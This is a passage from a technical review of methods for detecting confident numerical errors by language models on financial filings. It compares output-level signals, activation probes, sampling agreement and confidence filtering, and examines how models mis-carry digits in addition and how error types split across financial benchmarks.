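| Best single output-level signal | 0.615 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Trained combination of four output-level signals | 0.646 | 0.540 | 0.646 |
| Probe read before the answer begins | 0.727 | 0.699 | 0.715 |
| Probe read over the whole answer | 0.766 | 0.701 | 0.755 |

The probe that reads the whole answer beat the best single signal by 0.13 to 0.15, and all three 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero. On TAT-QA its lead was 0.06 to 0.12, but each model gave only 44 to 74 confident wrong answers there, and two of the three intervals included zero. Among the unsure TAT-QA answers, the combination of output-level signals did better than the probe for all three models.

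### How much the probe knows about the error

The 0.5 AUROC of guessing is the wrong baseline for the trained probe's 0.77, because a classifier trained on graded answers can learn that certain kinds of text go with wrong answers. As a control, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which cannot read a table. Even random activations depend on the input text, and this probe still reached 0.625 in a pilot with 800 questions. The difference suggests that the trained network adds about 0.14 to what a probe can learn from the wording alone. This comparison is rough, since the pilot covered all answers and the 0.77 covers only confident ones.

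The probe that reads the model's activations before the first word of the answer cannot detect a slip or a wrong formula that the model has not yet written. Yet among confident answers, it scored within 0.04 of the full probe for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and matched it for Llama-3.1-8B. This may mean that the probes mostly recognise questions on which the model tends to fail. That helps in deciding what to review, but it does not check the calculation.

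This reading would also help explain why the probe transferred badly. Training it on FinQA and testing it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lowered its AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output-level signals on the new dataset. Wang contrasts this with an earlier probe of arithmetic errors that transferred almost perfectly, though only between two sets of templated prompts. Using such a probe on a new kind of document would probably require grading a new set of answers first.

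### Which numerical errors escape

Wang also sorted the confident FinQA errors by type. The ranges in the table cover all three models, except that the AUROCs for scale errors and abstentions exclude Llama-3.1-8B, which produced too few of them.

| Kind of error | Share of confident errors | AUROC, combined output-level signals | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38–53% | 0.50–0.56 | 0.70–0.74 |
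| Selection | 27–38% | 0.57–0.69 | 0.66–0.76 |
| Sign | 11–12% | 0.47–0.61 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Scale | 3–4% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.72–0.73 |
| Abstention | 4–10% | 0.84–0.96 | 0.83–0.98 |

An abstention here is an incorrect reply that the filing does not contain the figure. Every signal detects abstentions easily, and leaving them out changed the probe's lead by only about 0.01 for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and slightly more for Gemma-2-9B.

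The output-level signals barely detect the largest group, computation errors (all the needed numbers but a wrong result). This group includes both arithmetic slips and wrong operations. A slip that changes from run to run would break the agreement among the eight samples, so wrong formulas probably account for much of the group. If so, the result fits the earlier argument that the digits after a wrong formula can be as probable as the digits after a right one. The same is true of a subtraction in the wrong order, and the signals do just as badly on sign errors.

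Selection errors, where a needed number is missing, are somewhat easier to detect, possibly because a model that cannot find a figure spreads its probability over several candidates. Many binding errors are selection errors, but Wang's classification does not distinguish between using the wrong year and using the wrong line of the table.

### Sending the most suspicious answers to a reviewer

If reviewers have time to check 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers on FinQA, choosing them at random catches 20% of all errors, choosing by P(True) catches 37%, and choosing by the probe catches 45%. For Gemma-2-9B, P(True) catches 32% and the probe catches 44%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe catches 38%, no more than the trained combination of output-level signals does.

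About 30 of every 100 answers from Qwen3-8B contain errors. If reviewers check the 20 answers that the probe ranks as most suspicious, they find 13 or 14 of these errors. The 80 unchecked answers still contain 16 or 17, so about one in five is wrong, compared with three in ten across all 100. Using P(True) to choose which 20 to check would leave about 19 errors.

The gap is wider for the confident errors alone. At the same 20% budget, the probe catches 40% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors and P(True) catches 23%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures are 26% and 7%. Wang also tried splitting the budget between the answers with the worst output-level scores and those with the worst probe scores, but this did not reliably beat the probe alone.

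### Where agreement works better

Repeated sampling performed better in other experiments. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, drew five answers to each of 130 prompts from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used the entropy of the answers as the signal. The answer was wrong 9.5% of the time when all five agreed, and the majority answer was wrong 62% of the time when they did not. Withholding the answer whenever there was any disagreement would have raised accuracy from 81% to 90.5% while leaving 81% of the prompts answered.

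That is a real gain for a monitor that needs only extra samples. Disagreement still missed 40 of the 101 errors, because all five samples gave the same wrong answer. The prompts also included tasks such as listing three colours in a particular data format, where the AUROC was 0.96. On the 50 school mathematics problems it was 0.68, but that figure is very uncertain because the four models' accuracies imply only 12 errors in 200 answers.

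Althoubi's study is a more informative comparison because it also included Qwen3-8B. On 500 mathematics problems, with reasoning off and eight samples per problem, agreement separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95. Wang reported 0.65 for the same model on FinQA, also with reasoning off and eight samples. The two studies differ in sampling settings and in how they score agreement, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. More plausibly, a model that fails at a hard mathematics problem goes wrong in many different ways, while a misleading table pushes it towards the same wrong number each time.

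Some of the success on mathematics also comes from answer length, a cruder signal. On the same 500 problems, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models, because harder problems lead to longer answers. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave 0.81 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, but this dropped to 0.47 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. Financial questions usually need only one or two operations, so length is probably less useful there.

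### Filtering solutions by confidence

Confidence has also improved results on competition mathematics. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, had open-weight models write 512 solutions to each problem and then used confidence to decide which of them get a vote. Their measure for a token at position $i$ is

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln P_i(j),$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. With $k = 2$, an even split gives 0.69, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 2.31. The value rises when one token dominates, because the alternatives then have very low probabilities. Fu and colleagues averaged $C_i$ over stretches of a solution, for example its last 2,048 tokens, so that a doubtful passage would not disappear in the average over the whole text.

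The table compares a plain majority vote with two alternatives. The first weights all 512 votes by average confidence. The second keeps only the 10% of solutions with the most confident endings and weights their votes.

| Model and contest | Majority vote | Weighted vote, all solutions | Weighted vote, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
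| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting alone changes almost nothing. Althoubi likewise found no weighted vote that significantly beat a plain majority across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and the two kinds of vote agreed 98.5% of the time. Filtering can help a great deal, as it did for DeepSeek-8B, but it can also hurt. This does not conflict with Althoubi's result, because Althoubi did not test filtering. HMMT 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain for DeepSeek-8B comes to about four problems and the loss for GPT-OSS-120B to about one. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence on wrong solutions, which they call a key limitation.

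Choosing among solutions is easier than monitoring. The filter compares solutions to the same problem, so a given level of confidence need not mean the same thing on easy and hard problems. It can select a right answer that lost the vote. But it always returns an answer, so if all 512 solutions agree on the wrong number, it returns that number.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) examines whether confidence also indicates the quality of the reasoning behind an answer. Across nine open-weight models and six benchmarks, picking the most confident solutions improved reasoning quality in some cases and lowered it in others.

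### Estimating the accuracy of a whole batch

A company might also want to know what share of its system's answers is right this week, without knowing which ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, tested this on ten mathematics and science benchmarks with nine models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. They recorded the entropy at each token, using the 20 most likely alternatives, and summarised each answer in eleven numbers such as the maximum, the mean and the sum. A small classifier trained on graded answers turned these into a probability $\hat{P}(x)$ that answer $x$ was right. The estimated accuracy of a batch $D$ is the average,

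$$\hat{A}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \hat{P}(x).$$

The average of $\hat{P}$ can match a model's accuracy even if $\hat{P}$ is no help with single answers. Of every 100 answers Qwen3-8B gives on FinQA, 83 are unanimous, and 64 of those are right. Of the other 17, 6 are right. If $\hat{P}$ is set to the accuracy of each group, it is 64/83, or 0.77, for unanimous answers and 6/17, or 0.35, for the others. Its average is then 0.70, which is the model's accuracy. But the 19 unanimous answers that are wrong have the same score as the 64 that are right, so no threshold can separate them.

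A batch estimate needs scores that are right on average, and random variation in individual answers mostly cancels out. If the probabilities are correct and errors are independent, the standard deviation of the actual share of right answers in a batch of $n$ is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 answers. But a larger batch will not correct scores that are wrong on average. If a new kind of filing had a confusing layout and unanimous answers about it were right only 60% of the time, the estimate would still give each of them a 0.77 probability of being right.

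The choice of training benchmarks strongly affected Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results. After training on one easy and one very hard mathematics benchmark, the estimates for the other eight benchmarks were off by an average of 3 percentage points for Phi-3.5-mini and 15 for GPT-OSS-20B. The typical error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, when training used one benchmark, and 6 to 16 when it used four. Training sets that mixed easy and hard questions worked best, probably because they gave the classifier examples of both success and failure.

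The method was better at ranking benchmarks by difficulty. With the same two training benchmarks, the rank correlation between estimated and actual accuracy was at least 0.90 for eight of the nine models. A company could therefore use it to find which kinds of question need attention, then grade a sample of those by hand. But it would have to repeat the calibration for each model. When Althoubi fitted a combined confidence score on Google's Gemma 3 models and applied it to the Olmo 3 models, the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a score fitted on Olmo 3.

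Log-probabilities can also mislead in the same study's single-answer results. For GPT-OSS-20B on a set of school mathematics problems, ranking answers by their average log-probability gave an AUROC of 0.33, so wrong answers tended to receive higher confidence scores than right ones. Summing the entropies over the whole answer gave 0.79 on the same problems. That sum grows with answer length, which may partly explain the better result.

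### Stronger models, reasoning and tools

Wang's models have 8 to 9 billion parameters and answered without using a reasoning mode or a calculator. Systems in use at the end of 2026 are much stronger and usually have both. A model with a calculator should make far fewer arithmetic slips, but it can still apply the wrong formula or add up the wrong column. The share of errors that repeat could therefore rise even as the total number of errors falls.

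Reasoning had a similar effect in Althoubi's comparison of Qwen3 with and without it, and agreement also became a slightly worse signal. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement for the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on the 500 mathematics problems and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the four other benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The differences are small, and agreement did no worse with reasoning on two of the five individual benchmarks.

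Evidence on larger commercial models comes mainly from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026). For each question, 50 samples were taken, and 53 people collected 265,000 answers in total to competition mathematics problems and to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's samples had an agreement rate of about 0.8 or more in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed the same kind of overconfidence in a smaller check. Models from different companies also shared confident errors more often than chance would predict, which makes asking a second model a less reliable way to catch them.

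The 48% may overstate the problem for numbers. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice, and Althoubi reports that shuffling the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29. Some of the agreement therefore depended on an option's position rather than its content, which cannot happen when a model writes a number freely. The participants also did not record which version of each model they used.

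None of these experiments tested a current frontier model with a calculator on questions about company filings, so Wang's 19% is a poor guide to how often such a system is confidently wrong today. The errors left after resampling were also hard for the other output-level signals to detect. This finding is more likely to apply to such a system, since it held for all three models on FinQA and for all four in Tan and colleagues' study.

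### Which services still provide log-probabilities

Many of these signals require token probabilities, which customers of commercial models often cannot get. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one participant says that no OpenAI reasoning model has offered them since o1-preview, the company's first. A later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message developers can expect from GPT-5 series models: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

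GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are a partial exception. According to the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, they return log-probabilities if the developer turns reasoning off, but the list comes back empty if the developer also requires the answer in a fixed data format, a common way to get a number out of a model reliably. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that the older GPT-4.1 nano returns up to 20 alternatives per token. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, on Google's forum, a developer reports that the Gemini interface rejected the request for Gemini 2.0 Flash and seemingly every other model tried.

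These are users' reports about particular versions, and companies change their interfaces often. People who run an open-weight model themselves can always read its probabilities. Everyone else can sample repeatedly or ask the model to state its confidence in words. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared these two options. Stated confidence was the better signal at every number of samples. Combining it with agreement between two samples worked better than using either signal alone with many more samples.

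## What model internals reveal about arithmetic errors

Wang's probe on model activations found some confident errors, but it may mostly have detected questions that the model tends to get wrong. Studies of simple addition examine more closely how the network calculates each digit, and whether the activations contain the right digit when the model writes a wrong one.

### How a model adds without writing anything down

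A model that answers "34 + 27 =" directly has to produce the sum in one pass through its layers, the successive stages of the network. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B does this. Its activations encode a number as positions on several circles, rather like the hands of several clocks. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle

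$$\theta_T(n) = \frac{2\pi n}{T},$$

and the main periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with period 10 gives only the last digit, since 51, 61 and 71 all sit at the same point. The circle with period 100 separates those three, but 60 and 61 are less than 4 degrees apart on it, so a small error blurs them. Suppose a rough reading of that circle puts the sum of 34 and 27 between 58 and 64. If the last digit is 1, the sum must be 61.

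*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes addition as parallel computations that are ambiguous in isolation but together determine the answer. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports separate neurons for the ones digit and the tens digit of a sum in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier work had found the same kinds of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do the addition, in clusters that each handle one period. The model uses the same neurons for questions about months. When asked which month is six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. To confirm this, they copied the relevant activations from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model wrote 14. When they did this with month questions that the model had answered wrongly, it still wrote the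 correct sum 63% of the time, which means the error in those cases came after the addition.

The transplant also made 114 more likely. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

### How a carry goes missing

Carries are awkward for a model because it writes numbers from left to right. It has to write the thousands digit before the hundreds digit, even though the hundreds may carry into the thousands. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B, which writes each digit as a separate token. They gave it 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and recorded the final-layer activations just before it wrote each digit.

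The correct digit in a column is $(r + c) \bmod 10$, where $r$ is the sum of the digits in that column and $c$ is the carry from the right. To find $c$, add up the parts of the numbers to the right of the column and divide by the column's place value. Wen and colleagues call the result the carry potential, $\Phi$, and the carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. They propose that the network represents $\Phi$ as a continuous quantity with some error $\varepsilon$, so that the carry it actually uses is

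$$\hat{c} = \lfloor \Phi + \varepsilon \rfloor, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

If $\Phi$ is just above a whole number, a small error can drop a carry. If it is just below, a small error can invent one. With $\delta$ for the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $Q(z)$ for the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the chance of a wrong carry is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \Phi) = Q\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

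In the Apple sum, 34,550 + 27,601, the thousands digits add up to 4 + 7 = 11. The digits to their right form 550 and 601, which add up to 1,151, so $\Phi$ is 1.151 and the carry is 1. That makes 12, so the thousands digit of the answer is 2 and the total is 62,151. If the network's estimate of $\Phi$ falls below 1, the carry becomes 0 and the thousands digit becomes 1. The other digits are unaffected, and the model writes 61,151.

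The model drops the carry only if its estimate is too low by more than 0.151. Wen and colleagues fitted $\sigma$ at about 0.05, which makes the chance about 1 in 800. The true chance is probably lower, because their sums were much longer. But if the second cost had been 27,451, the parts to the right would have added up to 1,001, and the chance of dropping the carry would have been 49%.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-4B invented a carry while adding 651,507,672,825, 369,229,089,834 and 294,552,136,401, which make 1,315,288,899,060. It wrote the first six digits correctly and then a 9 instead of an 8. The digits in that column add up to 18 and $\Phi$ is 0.899, which is below 1, so the carry into the column should have been 0, but the model's digit fits a carry of 1.

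The formula explains about 80% of the variation in error rates across values of $\Phi$. The fitted noise rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. At the digit position that Wen and colleagues examined most closely, 657 of 705 errors were off by one. They could also change the model's digit by pushing the activations in the direction that separates one carry from the next. In their examples, wrong digits changed after a smaller push than right ones, as expected if errors lie near a boundary.

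Some errors do not fit this account, because the column sum itself also seems to be wrong occasionally. The pattern differs for the first and last digits of a number. Wen and colleagues expect the carry to be harder to isolate in models that write several digits per token.

A model can learn a less fragile way to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small model trained only on multiplication learned an explicit carry when a blank token preceded each digit of the answer. The paper argues that large pretrained models never had training data that forced them to learn one.

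### Whether the same slip recurs

The noise $\varepsilon$ varies from one sum to another, not between runs of the same sum. Wen and colleagues used greedy decoding, under which the same prompt should give the same activations, so a model that drops the carry on one run should drop it on every run and give the same wrong digit.

With random sampling, the activations before the first wrong digit are still the same, but the choice of digit can vary. If the activations are only just past the boundary, the wrong digit might have a probability of 0.55 and the right one 0.45. Eight further samples would almost always expose that error, but would rarely do so if the wrong digit had a probability of 0.99. Wen and colleagues did not resample, so how often each case occurs is unknown. Since errors cluster near the boundaries, many carry slips would probably show up as disagreement between samples. That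 fits the earlier suggestion that the computation errors Wang's models repeated eight times came more from wrong formulas than from slips.

### Reading the correct answer from a wrong one

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether a model's internals contain the right digit when it writes a wrong one. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (about 1%), and the hundreds digit was wrong in all but one of these.

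The hundreds digit is the first one the model writes, so Sun and colleagues trained probes to predict it from the activations at the equals sign. Their data were 800 sums, about half of them wrong. Besides logistic regression and a small neural network, they tried a circular probe, which projects the activations $x$ onto a plane and converts the angle into a digit:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\operatorname{atan2}(w_1 \cdot x,\; w_2 \cdot x).$$

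In the last few layers, all three kinds of probe predicted the model's own digit with about 92% accuracy. When trained to predict the correct digit instead, they scored above 90%. A probe that just repeated the model's digit would have scored about 50% on this test, since half of those digits were wrong. A plain linear regression failed at both tasks, which is consistent with the circular encoding.

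Sun and colleagues detected errors either by comparing the two predictions and flagging the sum if they differed, or by training a single network to predict whether the model was right. Most of these detectors were over 90% accurate, and some were nearly 95% accurate. Results were similar for subtraction, for numbers of up to five digits, and for Phi-3, a model from Microsoft.

These accuracies come from a set in which half the answers were wrong. In normal use only about 1% of answers are wrong, so most flagged answers would be correct. A detector that is 90% accurate on both right and wrong answers would flag about 94 of the 104 errors in 10,000 sums, along with about 990 correct answers.

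### Whether the probe was doing the sum itself

A probe could also predict the correct digit by reading the two operands from the activations and adding them itself, even if the model had not computed the correct sum. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 5 of the model's 26 layers, where probes could read the operands' individual digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct sum did well only in much later layers. If a probe could add the operands itself, it should have done well at layer 5 too.

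This makes it unlikely that the probe did the whole sum, but it might have finished one that the model had partly worked out. Wen and colleagues could read the column sum from Qwen3-4B's final layer with 98.6% accuracy and the carry with 96.8%. A probe with access to both only has to add a carry of 0, 1 or 2. The layer-5 test also has a weakness, because about 560 training sums may be too few for a probe to learn addition from the operands as that layer encodes them. Sun and colleagues think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the right answer than that the model holds a clean copy of it.

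Feucht and colleagues' transplants are better evidence that a model can compute a correct sum and then not use it, because the model itself wrote the sum after the transplant. But their questions were about months and involved much smaller numbers.

### From detecting a slip to correcting it

Sun and colleagues then studied school word problems that need only addition. The model had to write each step as an equation, which gave them 685 steps to test. Detectors trained on these steps were 80% to 90% accurate, and detectors trained only on bare sums reached about 85% without retraining. When the model could write its steps freely, the best detector's accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 50% for guessing.

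The researchers also used a detector to trigger corrections. When it flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the calculation. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best messages, the model fixed 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 correct steps unchanged.

Re-prompting worked even less well on Wen and colleagues' longer sums, fixing only 0.08% of wrong digits. Two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, worked better. When the model's digit did not fit the two readings, the researchers replaced it with one that did, which fixed 30% of wrong digits and preserved 98% of right ones. Supplying the true carry instead of the probe's estimate raised accuracy per digit to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry estimate was the weaker of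 the two.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) suggests one reason a model may miss its own arithmetic errors. In four small models, the parts of the network that check a sum are in the middle layers and mainly check whether the numbers match on the surface. The models compute the sum itself in higher layers, after that check. This may also limit P(True).

### Financial questions and larger models

In *Dissecting the Ledger*, Mirajkar (2025) looked for the source of GPT-2 XL's arithmetic errors on ConvFinQA, a set of conversational financial questions. GPT-2 XL is a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Mirajkar copied activations from an intact run into a corrupted one and measured how far this restored the probability of the correct answer. The largest effect, at layer 46 of 48, was less than one percentage point. Switching off that layer's contribution cut the probability of a wrong answer from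 5.2% to 1.0%. Mirajkar calls this part of the network a "liar circuit", but switching off a layer so close to the output could make almost any answer less likely. Mirajkar does not report whether the right answer became more likely.

Mirajkar also trained a probe on made-up questions about revenue and costs, and it was 98% accurate on made-up questions about share prices. But both sets of questions came from templates, and neither required the model to find a figure in a filing.

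Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, probed models with up to 72 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The probe for the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.977, but on only 100 problems, which the researchers also used to choose the best layer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.724 on new problems, and they report no such test for the largest model. The largest model also got only 33% of the problems right, compared with 62% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. Unfinished or badly formatted answers might explain its low score, and a probe could detect those easily.

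For a 3-billion-parameter model, a probe applied after the first reasoning step already reached 0.79, often before any mistake could have appeared in the text. This again suggests the probe partly recognises hard problems. Having the models retry their answers lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying single slips in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. They restarted Qwen3 from many points in its wrong solutions to find where a correct answer had become almost unreachable. A sign error halfway through, for example, can ruin a solution that was going well. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to predict correctness gave at least a 50% chance of being right to 81% of the solutions lost in this way, compared with 47% of the failures from which the model could still have recovered.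 No single probe located the fatal step more accurately than a rule based on the length of the solution.

### Whether probes transfer between tasks

Sun and colleagues found that their probes carried over well to new questions, as did Mirajkar. Wang found the opposite on real filings. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) also found poor transfer in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They built a graph of which internal features influenced each step of Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning, then trained a classifier on properties of the graph, such as the number of active features. They consider the method to require too much computation for routine use.

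| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Result on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | bare sums | equations in word problems | about 85% accuracy, down from over 90% |
| Sun and colleagues | bare sums | freely written steps | 72% accuracy |
| Mirajkar | revenue and cost templates | share-price templates | 98% accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | synthetic arithmetic | school word problems | AUROC 0.57, down from 0.92 |
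| Wang | one set of filings | another set of filings | AUROC lower by 0.07 to 0.16 |

The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because the probes do not all measure the same thing. Sun and colleagues' detectors detect the next digit of a sum just before the model writes it, and this quantity is the same in a bare sum and in a word problem. Wang's probe and Zhao and colleagues' classifier learn whatever tends to accompany failure on their training questions, which can change with the task. Zhao and colleagues got better results by training on several tasks together, and their combined classifier scored 0.71 on the word problems and 0.91 on the synthetic arithmetic.

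Where a probe reads the activations may also matter. On the synthetic arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues' ordinary probes scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. These probes used activations averaged over a whole step, which could hide a signal that is strongest at the equals sign.

The errors Zhao and colleagues studied were also of a different kind. In one example, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 = 14, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98, which is correct arithmetic but the wrong operation. When they suppressed a single feature associated with multiplication, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. Internal signals can therefore reveal some wrong operations, at least when the expression determines the right one.

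### A correct sum of the wrong numbers

In a financial question, the right operands depend on the filing. In the earlier case, the model picks the cost of goods sold by mistake and writes "34,550 + 220,960 =". If it then writes 255,510, the correct sum, a probe for the model's answer and a probe for the correct answer will agree, and the detector will pass it. The detector would also pass 6,949 after "34,550 − 27,601 =".

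The addition experiments could not test for this because they supplied the operands in the prompt. Wang's probe detected some answers that were missing a needed figure, but it was trained on graded answers to financial questions and was not designed to identify the correct sum.

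## Error counts from financial question answering

The share of errors on filings that a detector of addition errors can catch depends on how often models add wrongly and how often they correctly add the wrong numbers. Published error counts differ widely. In one count, arithmetic or sign errors accounted for 1% of failures by agents with tools, whereas "computation" was the largest class of confident errors for Wang's small models, which had no tools. Much of the gap comes from differences in the questions, in whether a program did the arithmetic, and in how "computation" was defined.

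### Lookups and calculations

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes when a model has to calculate a number instead of copying it. They took sentences from the annual reports of S&P 500 companies, blanked out one number, and had 16 models fill it in using the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. For a pilot set of 300 numbers from nine companies, financial experts confirmed that the context determines each number and sorted the numbers by the calculation required.

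| Accuracy, pilot set | Lookup (212 numbers) | One item across periods or categories (58) | Two items (22) | Three or more items, or several steps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0% |

The last column is based on only eight numbers. Gemini restored six of them, and Claude and GPT-4.1 restored three each. Lookups are so common that they still produce many of the errors, including 13 of GPT-4.1's 31.

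The fall in accuracy is less clear in a larger set of 2,406 numbers from 453 companies. GPT-4.1 still dropped from 91% on lookups to 78% on calculations with two items, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 92% to 96%. Language models sorted the numbers in this set. A number was kept only if three models, all among those tested, agreed that the context determined it, a rule that would have dropped 24 of the 300 pilot numbers. The models that had restored the number correctly then voted on the type of calculation. Both steps may have removed hard calculations, so the pilot set is probably the better guide even though it is smaller.

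Lower accuracy on calculations can come from mistakes other than arithmetic, as in the case that Zhang and colleagues work through. A fund bought 90% of a venture that had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million, and the missing number was the price the fund paid. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 correctly calculated 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million, but the venture had borrowed part of the money. A table gives an 18.1% share of the mortgage as $7.2 million, so the whole mortgage is about $39.7 million. That leaves $22.4 million of equity, and 90% of it is $20.2 million, which only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out.

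Some models also made scale errors. Correcting them would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the larger set from 37.0% to 57.7%.

### Questions that supply all the numbers

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) uses no financial filings. Its questions come from templates on 58 financial topics, such as compound interest, and each template has a Python program that computes the correct steps. Each question states every number it needs, so a model cannot take one from the wrong column of a table.

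The researchers manually inspected six models' answers to the same 200 questions and gave each wrong answer one label. An error is "computational" if the method is right but a numerical result is wrong, and "conceptual" if the model misapplies a rule or formula. The table shows their figures as shares of wrong answers, converted from shares of all answers. The last four models in the table have 7 billion parameters each. Fin-R1 and Finance-Qwen are tuned for finance, and Mathstral for mathematics.

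| Model | Wrong answers out of 200 | Computational | Conceptual | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 39 | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59 | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Fin-R1 | 122 | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 132 | 67% | 26% | 8% |
| Mathstral | 153 | 47% | 40% | 13% |
| Finance-Qwen | 180 | 27% | 34% | 38% |

Qwen 2.5 made 88 computational errors and 34 conceptual errors, while GPT-5 mini made 15 and 19. This is consistent with computational errors falling first as models improve, but DeepSeek V3.2, the second most accurate of the six models, still made twice as many computational errors as conceptual ones.

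The labels may also overcount arithmetic slips. Xie and colleagues give GPT-5 mini's line 3,592,610.3 × 1.8632 = 6,693,751.51 as an example of a computational error. They call the multiplication incorrect and put the correct total at about 6.68 million, but the multiplication is right. Rounding the factor to 1.86 gives 6.68 million, so the disagreement seems to be about rounding. One example is weak evidence about the other 330 computational labels, but it suggests that some of them are not slips.

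The paper's example of a conceptual error is more convincing. GPT-5 mini solved a portfolio problem with the equation 47,408 + x = 0.8 (60,427 + x) and got x = 4,668. The algebra is correct, but the equation adds new money to the portfolio, whereas rebalancing only moves money within it. With the total held fixed, x would be about 934.

### Three agents on company filings

With real filings, a model also has to find the right numbers. NumTrace measures how well much stronger models do this. Zhu and colleagues put its 540 questions to agents built on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The questions cover financial statements (120), deferred pay for executives (200) and Form 13F, the quarterly report in which large investment managers list their holdings (220). The reference answers come from applying written rules to a frozen set of 2,163 documents.

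Each agent works in four stages. The model writes up to six search queries, each returning five passages. It quotes the lines it needs, then chooses a scale for each number and a formula for each requested figure. A program evaluates the formulas, so the model never has to do the arithmetic. The model then writes a short report from the results, and it has no other tools at any stage.

A scorer then gives each number in the report separate verdicts on its value, its binding, and whether the cited source is authoritative and supports the claim. A copied number passes the value check if its digits match those in the cited line, ignoring sign and factors of a thousand. A calculated number passes if its inputs match their sources and the formula gives the stated result. Wrong scales count as binding errors. The pass rates below exclude claims that the scorer could not check.

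| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements: value / binding | 98.5% / 98.2% | 99.6% / 99.3% | 91.6% / 92.5% |
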